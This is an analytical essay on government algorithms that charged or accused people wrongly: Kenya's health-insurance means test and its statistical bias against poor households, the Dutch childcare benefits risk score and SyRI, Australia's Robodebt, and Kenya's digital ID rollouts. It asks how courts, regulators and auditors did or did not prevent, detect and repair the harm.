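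Africa Uncensored's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical couple who grow maize in Murang'a County and have two children. Owning a phone adds 2,970 shillings to their estimated income, electricity adds 2,139, and an iron roof subtracts 1,710. Mud walls add 126. Each weight reflects only how an answer correlates with consumption after the formula accounts for the other answers, so a sign of poverty can raise the estimate. The couple earn 11,000 shillings a month, but the formula estimates 18,500, so their premium is about 509 shillings instead of 303.

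None of this was easy to find out. The Kenya Gazette's *The Social Health Insurance Regulations, 2024* (2024) define means testing circularly, as a method that uses the means testing instrument to decide whether a household can pay. The government published the formula in March 2024 but not the list of details that went into it. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told The Elephant that it was incomprehensible.

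### Why least squares overcharges the poor

The couple's bill is too high for a reason that anyone could have worked out from the method before collecting a single premium.

Here *y* is the logarithm of a household's true consumption per person, and *p* is the formula's prediction of *y*. In least squares, the errors (*y* minus *p*) are uncorrelated with the predictions, because otherwise different weights would fit the data better. The covariance of *p* and *y* therefore equals the variance of *p*. The usual measure of fit, *R²*, is the share of the variation in *y* that the formula explains, which is the variance of *p* divided by the variance of *y*.

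Now plot the predictions against the true values and draw the best straight line through them. Its slope is the covariance divided by the variance of *y*, which is exactly *R²*. If *m* is the mean of *y*, then on average:

prediction = *m* + *R²* × (*y* − *m*)

On average, a formula's prediction moves only a fraction *R²* of the way from the mean to a household's true value. A formula with an *R²* of 1 would get every household right, and one with an *R²* of 0 would predict the mean for every household. With an *R²* between 0 and 1, the predictions are on average too high for poor households and too low for rich ones.

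The journalists' reconstruction had an *R²* of 0.46 for rural households and 0.66 for urban ones. If a rural household consumes half as much as the typical household (the geometric mean), the logarithm of its relative consumption is −0.69. Multiplying that by 0.46 gives −0.32, which converts back to 73% of the typical level, so the formula overestimates the household's consumption by about 45%. For an urban household in the same position, the overestimate is about 27%.

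| True consumption, compared with the typical household | Average error, rural | Average error, urban |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | +111% | +60% |
| One half | +45% | +27% |
| The same | 0% | 0% |
| Double | −31% | −21% |
| Four times | −53% | −38% |

These are averages, and individual households vary widely around them. The calculation also assumes that the relationship is roughly linear at the extremes. The real bias is somewhat smaller than in the table, because some households that look very poor in the survey data forgot to report part of their spending.

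The minimum premium limits the harm from estimation errors for the poorest households. The 300-shilling minimum corresponds to an income of about 10,900 a month, so a household that lives on 6,000 pays 300 whether the formula estimates its income at 6,000 or 10,000. That is still 5% of its income. The household is overcharged only if the estimate exceeds 10,900.

This bias matters much less for other uses of a proxy means test. Togo's emergency programme paid the people with the lowest scores, and pulling every score towards the middle doesn't change their order. Kenya calculates the premium from the score itself, so the premium includes the whole error.

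Officials could remove the bias by dividing each prediction's distance from the mean by *R²*. The estimates would then be right on average at every level of consumption. But the 43 details don't contain enough information to tell a struggling farmer with a radio from a comfortable one, and the correction would magnify the resulting errors for individual households. With the rural *R²*, the average squared error would more than double, and some poor households would get much larger bills than they do now.

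### Rebuilding the formula

For *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that specialises in data, set out to measure the errors. It published the investigation on 4 May with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian. Africa Uncensored, its Kenyan partner, had asked the SHA in August 2025 for the formula, the variables and their weights. The SHA did not acknowledge the request, so the journalists complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered it to respond. In November the SHA sent a ten-page document with the formula and the variables but not the weights.

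The journalists had little need for the original weights because they could recalculate them. They got the 2021 survey from Kenya's statistics bureau and matched each variable to a question in it. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, they then fitted the rural and urban regressions on 80% of the households and tested them on the other 20%. Academics at three universities reviewed the work.

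The rebuilt formula overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and estimated it correctly for 16%. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the richest. The journalists found that, of the poorest 40% of households, roughly those below the official poverty line, the formula placed 39% above that group. Of the poorest quarter, it placed more than half too high.

The formula misses 39% of the poorest 40% of households (its exclusion error), which is clearly better than the 60% that random selection would miss. The share of poor households that pay too much may be different, because the formula can correctly place a household in the poorest 40% and still charge it too much. The 80% figure is more relevant to premiums, though it includes households that pay the minimum either way.

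The error is also worse for some poor households than for others. Wealthier households in the survey are more likely to have electricity, so the formula is more likely to mistake poor families who have it for well-off ones. The same is true of poor households whose head finished secondary school, those in richer counties and those made up mostly of women. One household in the survey is an elderly farmer and his wife, who sometimes skip meals. They have a covered toilet and a radio, and he did a year of vocational school. The formula would charge them more than two and a half times what they should pay.

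The replica may differ from the formula that the SHA runs. The agency might have cleaned the data or adjusted the predictions without mentioning it in the document. Trained interviewers collected the survey data, whereas people registering with the SHA fill in a form themselves and may have reasons not to report a fridge. The SHA says it takes some answers from government databases to avoid such omissions. These differences could change the size of the bias against the poor, but they are unlikely to remove it because it comes from the method.

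Another published test has since been withdrawn. In *Social protection in Kenya*, a working paper for the United Nations University's development economics institute, Ng'ang'a and Khaoya (2025) designed a proxy means test for the health ministry to use. The paper's abstract gave an exclusion error of 25.9% for the poorest 40%, well below the journalists' 39%, and only 2.7% for the poorest quarter, which is very hard to reconcile with the journalists' finding of more than half. They withdrew the paper in May 2026, the month the journalists' investigation came out, without stating a reason in the notice. Khaoya had worked on the SHA's formula.

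### What the consultants could and couldn't fix

The SHA had hired IDinsight, an international data consultancy, to evaluate its formula. IDinsight delivered its report at the end of September 2024, and The Elephant quotes from it. The consultants called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". They said the survey had too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest places, and that several economic shocks since 2020 had made it out of date. Without new data, they said, the formula was "highly likely to miscalculate means and the corresponding contributions".

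No new national survey was available, so IDinsight recommended managing the risk in the short term and giving people a way to contest their premiums. It also proposed a different model that would first sort households into low, middle and high income, then place them in narrower bands. Fixed rules would then override some results. For example, a household whose head was retired or had no job would go into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings, where everyone pays the minimum.

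IDinsight tried this on data it had collected itself and reported a 7% improvement in predictions for low-income households. It did not guarantee any overall improvement at launch, and said it could not give accuracy figures without current national data.

Lighthouse Reports built this version too, and it put 47% of households in the correct band, against 54% for the simple regression. This doesn't necessarily conflict with IDinsight's result, because IDinsight designed its changes for the Kenya of 2024 and tested them on recent data, while the journalists could test them only on the 2021 survey. Both models gave nearly half of low-income households estimates that were too high.

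IDinsight told the journalists that improving the model's overall performance was outside its contract. It says it gave technical recommendations and new data, and left the SHA and the telecoms company Safaricom to implement them. In November 2025 the SHA described the simple regression to the journalists, which suggests that it never adopted the new model.

### Accuracy for the rich

Khaoya worked on the formula in 2023 for Palladium, a consultancy that used American aid money to advise the health ministry. He told The Elephant that the designers knew about the problem and had to choose whose incomes to get right. They could classify poor households correctly and underestimate rich ones, or get the rich right and overestimate more of the poor. The government chose the second option.

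He explained that a rich person who gets a low bill "will never own up", while a poor person who gets a high one has a reason to appeal. This is a sensible point, since complaints reveal only the errors that hurt the person complaining.

Money probably mattered as well. If officials had cut every rural estimate by 31%, households at half the typical level would have paid the right amount on average, but those at twice the typical level would have paid 47% of what they owed instead of 69%. The SHA would have billed rural informal workers nearly a third less in total. One engineer who helped build the formula told the journalists that the government had asked for changes so that "people contribute more".

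The choice didn't even achieve much accuracy for the rich, if the replica is close to the real formula, because it still underestimates most of them. (Salaried people, however rich, pay on their actual salary, so this concerns landlords, traders and others without a payslip.)

The argument also depends entirely on the appeals process, and an overcharged household may have to go without cover while it waits for an answer. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi, used the automated appeal line when she was pregnant and struggling to pay. Lighthouse Reports says the line rejected her appeal without giving a reason. One case cannot show how often that happens, and in its reported statements on appeals, the SHA doesn't say how many people have appealed or won.

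Officials had little excuse for not preparing a way for people to challenge the test. In July 2024, three months before the launch, a committee of Kenya's upper house complained that the health ministry could not explain how people could do this, according to the Senate of Kenya's *Report on the Consideration of the Social Health Insurance (General) Regulations, 2024* (2024).

### The Authority's defence

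The SHA did not answer the journalists' questions before publication, but it issued a statement two days later. Its best argument, quoted by Nairobi Leo, is that under the old fund someone earning a million shillings a month paid 1,700, or 0.17%, while an informal worker earning 10,000 paid 500, or 5%. A flat fee does fall hardest on the poor, and the new rule would cut that informal worker's premium to 300 shillings if the SHA knew the worker's income.

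The SHA doesn't know it, though. The hypothetical couple in Murang'a would have paid 500 shillings under the old fund, or 4.5% of their income. The formula overestimates their income and charges them about 509, so they lose the whole saving the reform should have given them. Any household whose estimated income exceeds about 18,200 shillings pays more than the old fee, and Nduta's estimate was above that.

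The SHA also says that its premiums are mostly low. Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, reports that 92% of informal households have a premium of 850 shillings or less, with 45% paying between 300 and 500. But accuracy depends on how premiums compare with income, which these figures don't show. The 92% includes Nduta's household, with its premium of 650 shillings, and any household that has to pay 850 when it should pay 300.

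The SHA's more important claim is that it sorts households into bands and charges the lowest rate in each one, to make up for overestimates. The replica could have missed this adjustment, and if the SHA makes it, the true overcharging is smaller than the journalists found. But Nairobi Leo's long account of the statement gives no error rate or band widths, and a narrow band would barely help a household that the formula has overestimated by 45%. The SHA could settle this by running its current method on the 2021 survey and publishing the result.

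The government also pays the whole premium for some of the poorest people, whom the SHA identifies from social protection records, and informal workers can pay in instalments (Bosire, *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*). Instalments would have spared Nduta the lump sum but would not have reduced the total she had to pay.

Africa Check reported on 25 November 2026 that the SHA was still using the questionnaire and the 2.75% rule. President William Ruto had just told parliament that 33.7 million people were registered. But registration doesn't guarantee cover, and only 4.78 million of the 16.8 million principal members were actively contributing, according to the SHA's report for the period to March 2026. About 4.2 million of those principal members have salaries. If all of them were contributing, only about 600,000 of the 12.6 million informal members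 were, or about one in twenty.

High premiums are only one possible reason for this. Healthy people may see no point in paying, and some hospitals say the SHA owes them money, which makes cover less attractive. Still, the formula was meant to raise money from informal workers, and very few of them are paying.

### Would another method do better?

Proxy means tests go back to the 1990s, when the World Bank economist Margaret Grosh helped formalise them. Governments in Egypt, Indonesia and Rwanda, among others, have used them to choose who gets aid. Lighthouse Reports cites studies in which the tests identified poor households better than some alternatives did. It also cites a report for Australia's aid agency, which found that they missed between 44% and 71% of the poor in four countries. Kenya's 39% is below that range, though the definitions may differ.

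Supporters can argue that a formula at least has no relatives in the village to favor, and they can point to what happened in Kenya before it was used. In 2020 the government began paying insurance premiums for poor families and let counties choose the families, often by asking village elders and health volunteers. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024), a brief based on interviews with national and county officials and others involved, found that politicians sometimes used the places to reward their own supporters. The scheme enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48% completed registration, and many didn't know they were in it.

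Critics reply that a household's income can collapse overnight while its roof stays the same. Lishenga made this argument in World Health Expo's *Is proxy means testing ideal for Kenya’s healthcare landscape?* on 4 September 2024, four weeks before the launch. He expected errors and public mistrust, and thought simpler, more transparent methods could do the same job.

One such method is to give free cover to whole groups, such as people over 70 or everyone in a drought-prone district. KEMRI-Wellcome lists this among the ways to reach people whom income tests miss. It costs more because some of those people aren't poor, but nobody has to prove facts about their home, such as what kind of toilet it has. The journalists did not compare the formula with any alternative, so their results don't show that Kenya should have chosen a different method.

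The SHA could have protected most people from the formula's worst errors by charging informal households either the formula's figure or the old monthly fee of 500 shillings, whichever was lower. The earlier idea of using new software only to add people to a benefit works the same way. But the SHA would have lost revenue it wanted from better-off informal households.

### Who knew, and who could stop it

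A test could have caught the main error at least six months before the launch. The survey already existed when the government published the formula in March 2024, and a ministry statistician with the list of variables could have done what the journalists did. Such a test could not have shown how people would fill in the form, whether a hospital would demand a year's payments at once or whether anyone would answer an appeal, but a trial in one county might have.

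But if Khaoya is right that officials chose to put up with the errors, they already knew which way the errors ran. There were other warnings, though the evidence for some of them is weaker. One anonymous source told The Elephant that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had cautioned that the formula would misjudge irregular earnings. Another said that people inside the health ministry had resisted, and that the system was "bulldozed through" under pressure from "a very high place". The evidence for IDinsight's warning is much stronger, because that warning is in writing.

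The people who knew most about the system had no authority over its launch. IDinsight worked for the agency it was evaluating and finished days before the start date, when stopping the launch would have been most embarrassing. Kenya's Auditor-General could examine the system's contract, but did not report findings until after the launch.

The Senate committee came closest to having that authority. It invited the health minister to three meetings, but the minister attended none and sent a senior official to one, who could not satisfy the senators. They recommended annulling the regulations, in part because the ministry could not explain the means test or the premium formula. The same premium rules were still in use in November 2026. The launch went ahead while a court appeal was pending, according to the accountancy firm EY (2024).

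Kenya mainly lacked someone able to stop the launch, although a published test might have made that easier. The senators had to argue about a formula that nobody would explain to them. If they could have said that it overestimated four in five of the poorest households, the minister would have found it harder to stay away. IDinsight's report was not public until May 2026, after the SHA had billed millions of people.

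The minimum list of safeguards requires an agency to publish its errors before launch, and the earlier calculation of a test's value assumed that a ministry would drop software that failed. Kenya's government launched despite a failing result. The list therefore also needs a pass mark, such as the largest share of poor households that a formula may overcharge. Officials would have to set the pass mark before they see the results, and someone who doesn't need the revenue would have to hold the power to refuse a launch that misses it.

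## Do strong institutions prevent harm?

In Kenya, the people who knew about the formula's errors had no power to stop its launch. The Netherlands and Australia each had a privacy regulator, an ombudsman, a national auditor and independent courts, yet both ran benefit systems that for years wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people. Those who argue that a state should build its institutions first need to explain why these institutions did not prevent that harm.

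Oversight can *prevent* harm by keeping a bad system from starting, *detect* it by finding out what a running system did and stopping it, or *repair* it by paying people back. It helps to consider these separately.

### The childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state covers part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households. The benefits office, part of the tax authority, pays households in advance and takes back any overpayment after checking the claim, which makes fraud fairly easy. From 2011 politicians wanted the office to focus on catching fraud, especially after a criminal group registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

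From 2013 the office used a risk score to choose which claims its staff would check by hand. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, describes the score in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), its decision to fine the finance minister. A self-learning algorithm, which adjusts itself as it processes more cases, combined dozens of indicators to estimate how likely a claim was to contain a mistake. One indicator was the number of children, and from March 2016 to October 2018 another was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. As a result, parents without Dutch nationality who also matched other indicators faced more manual checks.

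The office had added the nationality indicator because of what earlier inspections had found. That is a weak reason, because if inspectors had already been checking foreign parents more often, they would have found more mistakes among them even if all parents made mistakes at the same rate.

The authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. It judged the indicator unlawful because the office could have achieved its purpose with a less intrusive use of the data, and discriminatory because the unequal treatment was disproportionate to its aim. It also condemned the office for asking about applicants' nationality when investigating organised fraud, and for keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. The office should have deleted these records in 2014, but the system still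 held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

The score only decided whom to check, and most of the damage came from what the office did next. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists the criteria for recognising victims, which include whether staff stopped payments without looking at the individual case, demanded far too many documents, or refused claims over the slightest irregularity. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted that the office had to reclaim the whole benefit if a parent could not account for part of the costs. A parent who had left a small part of the childcare bill unpaid could therefore have to repay a full year's benefit.

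By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, out of almost 70,000 it had assessed, according to the finance ministry's answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). The count covers the office's whole treatment of parents, so it doesn't show how many of them the risk score had picked out.

The total is also in dispute. The newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and that senior officials had ignored internal warnings about it, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If so, at most about 24,000 of the recognised parents were genuine victims. The ministry calls the story incorrect and incomplete. It argues that its postal records show only that the office sent a standard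 letter, not how the parent responded. Settling the question would require reassessing every parent, which the ministry has ruled out.

### From the first tip to the fine

In April 2017 someone told the data protection authority that the benefits office recorded second nationalities in spreadsheets and seemed to check foreign parents more often. A similar tip came in July. The tax authority replied that month that it had no data on second nationalities and did not select parents by nationality. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this reply had been wrong or incomplete.

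The authority first visited the office that same month, two years after the first tip, and published its findings fifteen months later. Computable reported that it had planned to announce a penalty in autumn 2020 but lacked the staff. It imposed the €2.75 million fine in November 2021. In April 2022 it issued a second fine, a record €3.7 million, for a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people that the tax office had kept for over six years, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

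The office removed nationality from the risk score eighteen months after the first tip, perhaps because of the authority's questions. The first fine came three years later.

Other institutions had reason to act early too. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the office, advised it in a memo to compensate a group of parents it had wronged, but her superiors did not follow the advice. Later that year the national ombudsman concluded that the office's approach was disproportionately harsh. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021, more than three years after the ombudsman's report.

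### SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication), the Dutch fraud-scoring system that Alston criticised, combined personal data from several public bodies and was separate from the benefits office's risk score. The government had used it since 2014, according to Human Rights Pulse's *Dutch court finds SyRI algorithm violates human rights norms in landmark case*. Unlike its forerunners, it had a legal basis, so it is a good test of whether having one protects people.

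On 5 February 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (court summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges accepted that a state may use new technology to fight fraud, but the intrusion also has to be proportionate. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people SyRI flagged could check how it selected them. The judges also saw a substantial risk of discrimination and stigma, because the government used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods (Liberties, *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*).

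The case against SyRI succeeded because outsiders could not verify how the system worked, and nobody had to prove that it had wrongly accused a particular person. A court could have applied the same reasoning on the day SyRI started, but courts rule only when someone sues, and this case did not begin until 2018.

### Nine algorithms, then 433

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's supreme audit institution, looked for problems without waiting for a complaint. To do this, it first had to write a list of basic requirements for algorithms, because the government had none. It wrote the list in 2021, eight years after the benefits office introduced its risk score.

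The Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). Some of the nine only supported officials, for instance by sending traffic fines to the right address, while others made decisions partly automatically. The auditors used a risk analysis to choose the nine (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022), so the two-thirds failure rate is not an estimate for the whole government.

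The auditors also warned that withdrawing an algorithm has risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports a wider count that the auditors published in October 2024. The government was using or had tested 433 AI systems, and nobody had properly assessed the dangers of about half. Only 5%, about 22 systems, were in the official public register. The childcare scandal had brought down a government more than three years earlier, but it had not made checks before launch routine.

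### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had received too much in benefits by comparing the earnings they reported each fortnight with the yearly income in their tax records. If the two did not match and the claimant didn't supply payslips or other proof, the software divided the yearly figure by 26 and used the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

In a simplified example, a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a claimant earns above 150. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earns nothing and correctly receives 600 dollars each time. She then finds a job that pays 2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her tax record shows 26,000 dollars for the year, which the software averages to 1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 175 dollars,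 so the software calculates that she was overpaid 425 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights. It bills her for 5,525 dollars, although she owes nothing.

Every figure in her tax record and benefit claims was correct. The mistake was to assume a steady income, which many people who move on and off benefits don't have. Averaging can also miss real debts. Suppose someone claims all year, earns 300 dollars in half the fortnights and nothing in the others, and reports none of it. That person is overpaid by 975 dollars, but the software finds no debt because their income averages 150 dollars a fortnight.

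The law required officials to use what people had actually earned. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by an Australian financial regulator, says the scheme "did not comply with the income calculation provisions" of the Social Security Act. In November 2014, eight months before the scheme launched, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging income did not comply with the legislation. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that there is no evidence this advice reached the department that developed and launched the scheme.

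External checks failed as well. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel witnesses, examined the government's lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner as checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing. Tribunal members ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, but it carried on averaging. The tribunal didn't publish those decisions, so other claimants could not cite them. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw, calls the Commission's comments on the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner damning.

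The robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Each month the scheme continued added an average of about A$33 million in debts and 7,700 people.

### How long the systems ran

| Practice | Started | Stopped | Time in use | What ended it |
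|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality in the Dutch risk score | March 2016 | October 2018 | 2 years 7 months | The benefits office dropped it after the regulator had asked about it |
| Nationality searches in Dutch fraud investigations | 2013 | June 2019 | About 6 years | The office banned them after the regulator's first visit |
| SyRI | 2014 | February 2020 | 5 to 6 years | A district court ruling |
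| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months | A case in the Federal Court |

None of the institutions prevented a launch, but they detected the harm, usually after someone outside government reported it to them. Informants tipped off the Dutch regulator, and campaigners and benefit claimants brought the court cases.

Telangana was hardly slower, since its court-ordered recheck also came after six years. But it kept the technology, while the Dutch and Australian practices ended.

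### Repair

The Netherlands pays each recognised victim at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The operation had cost €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, about a quarter of it for this basic compensation, and the government has budgeted €11.3 billion in total. The two fines together come to less than a thousandth of the cost so far. They also came out of public money, so they can't have deterred many officials.

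The compensation process has also gone badly. An initial quick check turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised. Judges ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it missed the deadline in 14,083 cases, or 79%. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that penalty payments no longer worked as an incentive. The ministry says compensation for further losses would have taken at least ten to twenty more years through the original committee, so it has opened faster routes and aims to finish by the end of 2027. One of those routes handles about 300 claims a month and needs to reach 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

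Courts are still extending what the state owes. On 25 November 2026 the Council of State ruled on parents whom the agency had refused compensation and who suspect that it once labelled them as deliberate or grossly negligent overclaimers. The agency must give more information about such labels in these cases (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie*, 2026). The same week, *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) reported an interim judgment that the state had acted unlawfully towards one mother's children, because it could have foreseen that years of reclaiming money would harm them too.

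Australia moved faster at first. In 2020 the government apologised, refunded money, cancelled debts and settled a class action for A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered information that was not reflected in the settlement. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is about A$3,800 per claimant. The scheme was meant to recover money, but it has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

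Even then, Parliament had to pass a law so that the payments would not count as income and reduce people's benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The bill passed in September (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its share of the settlement (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

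### Insufficient, or the reason anyone knows?

Critics can conclude that strong institutions are not enough, since two of the states with the strongest institutions launched these systems anyway. Defenders of these institutions can answer that without a regulator, courts and a public inquiry, nobody would have learned the scale of the harm, and the parents and claimants would still be in debt.

Scandals are a poor sample for judging whether strong institutions prevent harm. When a government lawyer stops a bad system at the design stage, it rarely makes the news, so the famous cases make strong institutions look worse at prevention than they are. Scandals also surface mostly in countries with open records, and this biases the index's count of reported misuse too.

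The Dutch audits are better evidence, because the auditors also examined systems that nobody had complained about. Their results favour the critics on prevention, but the defenders have the stronger case on repair. Repair took subpoenas, court orders and a lot of money, none of which a short list of safeguards provides.

The safeguards missing before launch were much smaller. The Australian government already had the legal advice it needed, and a rule that such advice must be published and sent to whoever approves the launch might have been enough. In the *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, ministers accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations at least in principle and agreed that the existing checks should have ended the scheme long before the Federal Court did. The Dutch office could have counted how often its score selected foreign and Dutch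 parents whose claims turned out to be correct. Neither step needed a new regulator, though someone outside the department would have had to insist on it.

By the end of 2025, the Netherlands had spent €6.9 billion on repair, a large part of what Togo's whole economy produces in a year. A poor government that made the same mistake could probably repay only a fraction of the damage, so it has even more reason than the Dutch to assign its first oversight staff to checks before launch.

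## Can safeguards be added after launch?

Governments that deploy first usually promise to add safeguards later. Digital ID is a good test of whether they can, because Kenya and India both enrolled most of their people before they had a data protection law. Judges, auditors and legislators then tried to impose rules on systems that were already running.

### Kenya enrols first

Kenya's National Assembly created a national register in late 2018, in a bill that also amended several other laws. The register was to be the single source of personal information on every citizen and registered foreigner, according to the High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020). It would give each person a number and include records from other government databases. The bill defined biometrics to include earlobe shape, voice and DNA.

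In March 2019 Kenya's government began a 30-day drive to enrol everyone for an identity number called Huduma Namba. It at first made registration compulsory. About 38 million people enrolled, according to Nairobi News' *Ruto quashes Uhuru’s Huduma Namba, Kenyans to be identified digitally*. The Data Protection Act did not come into force until that November.

Three human rights organisations went to court. One of them, the Nubian Rights Forum, represents a minority whose members often had to supply extra proof of nationality to get an ordinary ID card. It argued that if the government tied the new number to health care, cash transfers and schooling, people who had struggled to get that card would lose those services too.

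Their witness Anand Venkatanarayanan, an Indian cybersecurity expert, explained that fingerprint software declares a match if enough points on two prints line up. Two scans of the same finger never line up perfectly, because of sweat and the finger's position, so officials have to choose a threshold. A high threshold lets someone whose fingers have changed with age or manual work enrol twice, while a low one makes the software mistake some newcomers for people already on the register and turn them away. A later law can't remove this trade-off, but it can give people the software turns away another way to prove who they are.

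In January 2020 the judges let the scheme go ahead with two restrictions. They barred the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates as "intrusive and unnecessary". They also told the government not to proceed until it had "an appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework", according to Privacy International's *Data Protection Impact Assessments and ID systems*. The ban changed little, since the government had already said it would not collect this data, but the second condition could have mattered more. The judges thought the scheme "appeared to have been rushed", and warned that a data protection law is no use until someone enforces it.

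In October 2020 the executive supplied the missing framework itself by issuing two sets of regulations, which Parliament did not debate. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID*, one set made the register Kenya's primary source of identification, and the other supplied a legal basis for using the data in it. The government also appointed a Data Commissioner to enforce the new Act. On 18 November the interior minister announced the rollout of the cards.

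### A new law for old data

Katiba Institute, an organisation that litigates on Kenya's constitution, sued six days later. The Data Protection Act requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk, and the ministry had not done one. The government replied that the Act did not cover Huduma Namba data.

Justice Jairus Ngaah of the High Court of Kenya rejected that defence in *Republic v Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021). Courts normally presume that a new law does not apply to the past, because it is unfair to impose duties on people for things they have already done. But Ngaah reasoned that the right to privacy came from the 2010 constitution, so the state already had to protect people's data in March 2019, and the Act added no new burden. He wrote that the state "chose to put the cart before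 the horse" and that its actions now had to be judged by the Act.

The Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kasait, opposed the suit. She argued that the plaintiffs should have complained to her office first, as the Act provides, and also that the Act did not apply retroactively. Ngaah told her she could not argue both. He turned away one plaintiff, the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai, for skipping the complaints procedure, but let Katiba continue in the public interest. Regulators often make procedural arguments like hers, but her opposition is still a bad sign for anyone who expects a regulator created after a system's launch to challenge the ministry that runs it.

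Ngaah quashed the rollout decision and ordered the ministry to complete an assessment before processing data or issuing cards. By then the state had issued more than 10 million cards and spent 10 billion shillings, about 90 million dollars, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. Katiba had not asked him to order any deletion. The Act's definition of processing includes storage, so on a strict reading the order should have stopped the ministry from keeping the records until it finished the assessment, though Ngaah did not say so.

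The ministry carried out the assessment but had not published it when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote about the case. The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety* reports that in 2022 the Court of Appeal refused to suspend Ngaah's orders, partly because the government was already complying. So a court can make a government carry out a safeguard late. But an impact assessment is meant to help a state decide whether to collect data at all, and this one came more than two and a half years after the collection. It could still influence who saw the data and how the cards worked.

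Huduma Namba ended because of an election. William Ruto, who became president in September 2022, dropped it and called it "a complete fraud" that had lost almost 15 billion shillings. According to The Standard's *Revealed*, the interior ministry continued its appeal even after Ruto had started a replacement, and its lawyer told the judges that the data would be safe.

What happened to the data is less clear. In August 2025, more than six years after enrolment, the MP Stephen Mule asked parliament, which had created the register, "Where did that data go?" (People Daily, *MP questions fate of Huduma Namba data, pushes for single ID system*, 2025).

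### Maisha Namba and the cost of a halt

Ruto's replacement system, Maisha Namba ("life number"), gives each person one number from birth to death. It also includes a chip card, a digital ID and a master population register. The interior minister amended the regulations for it on 25 October 2023, and the pilot began a week later. On 5 December, Justice John Chigiti halted it because it lacked an impact assessment.

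The same omission had stopped the cards two years earlier. Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* reports that Katiba was again among those who sued. Kenya now had a data protection law, a regulator and a clear precedent from the first judgment, but the government still did not do the assessment before launch.

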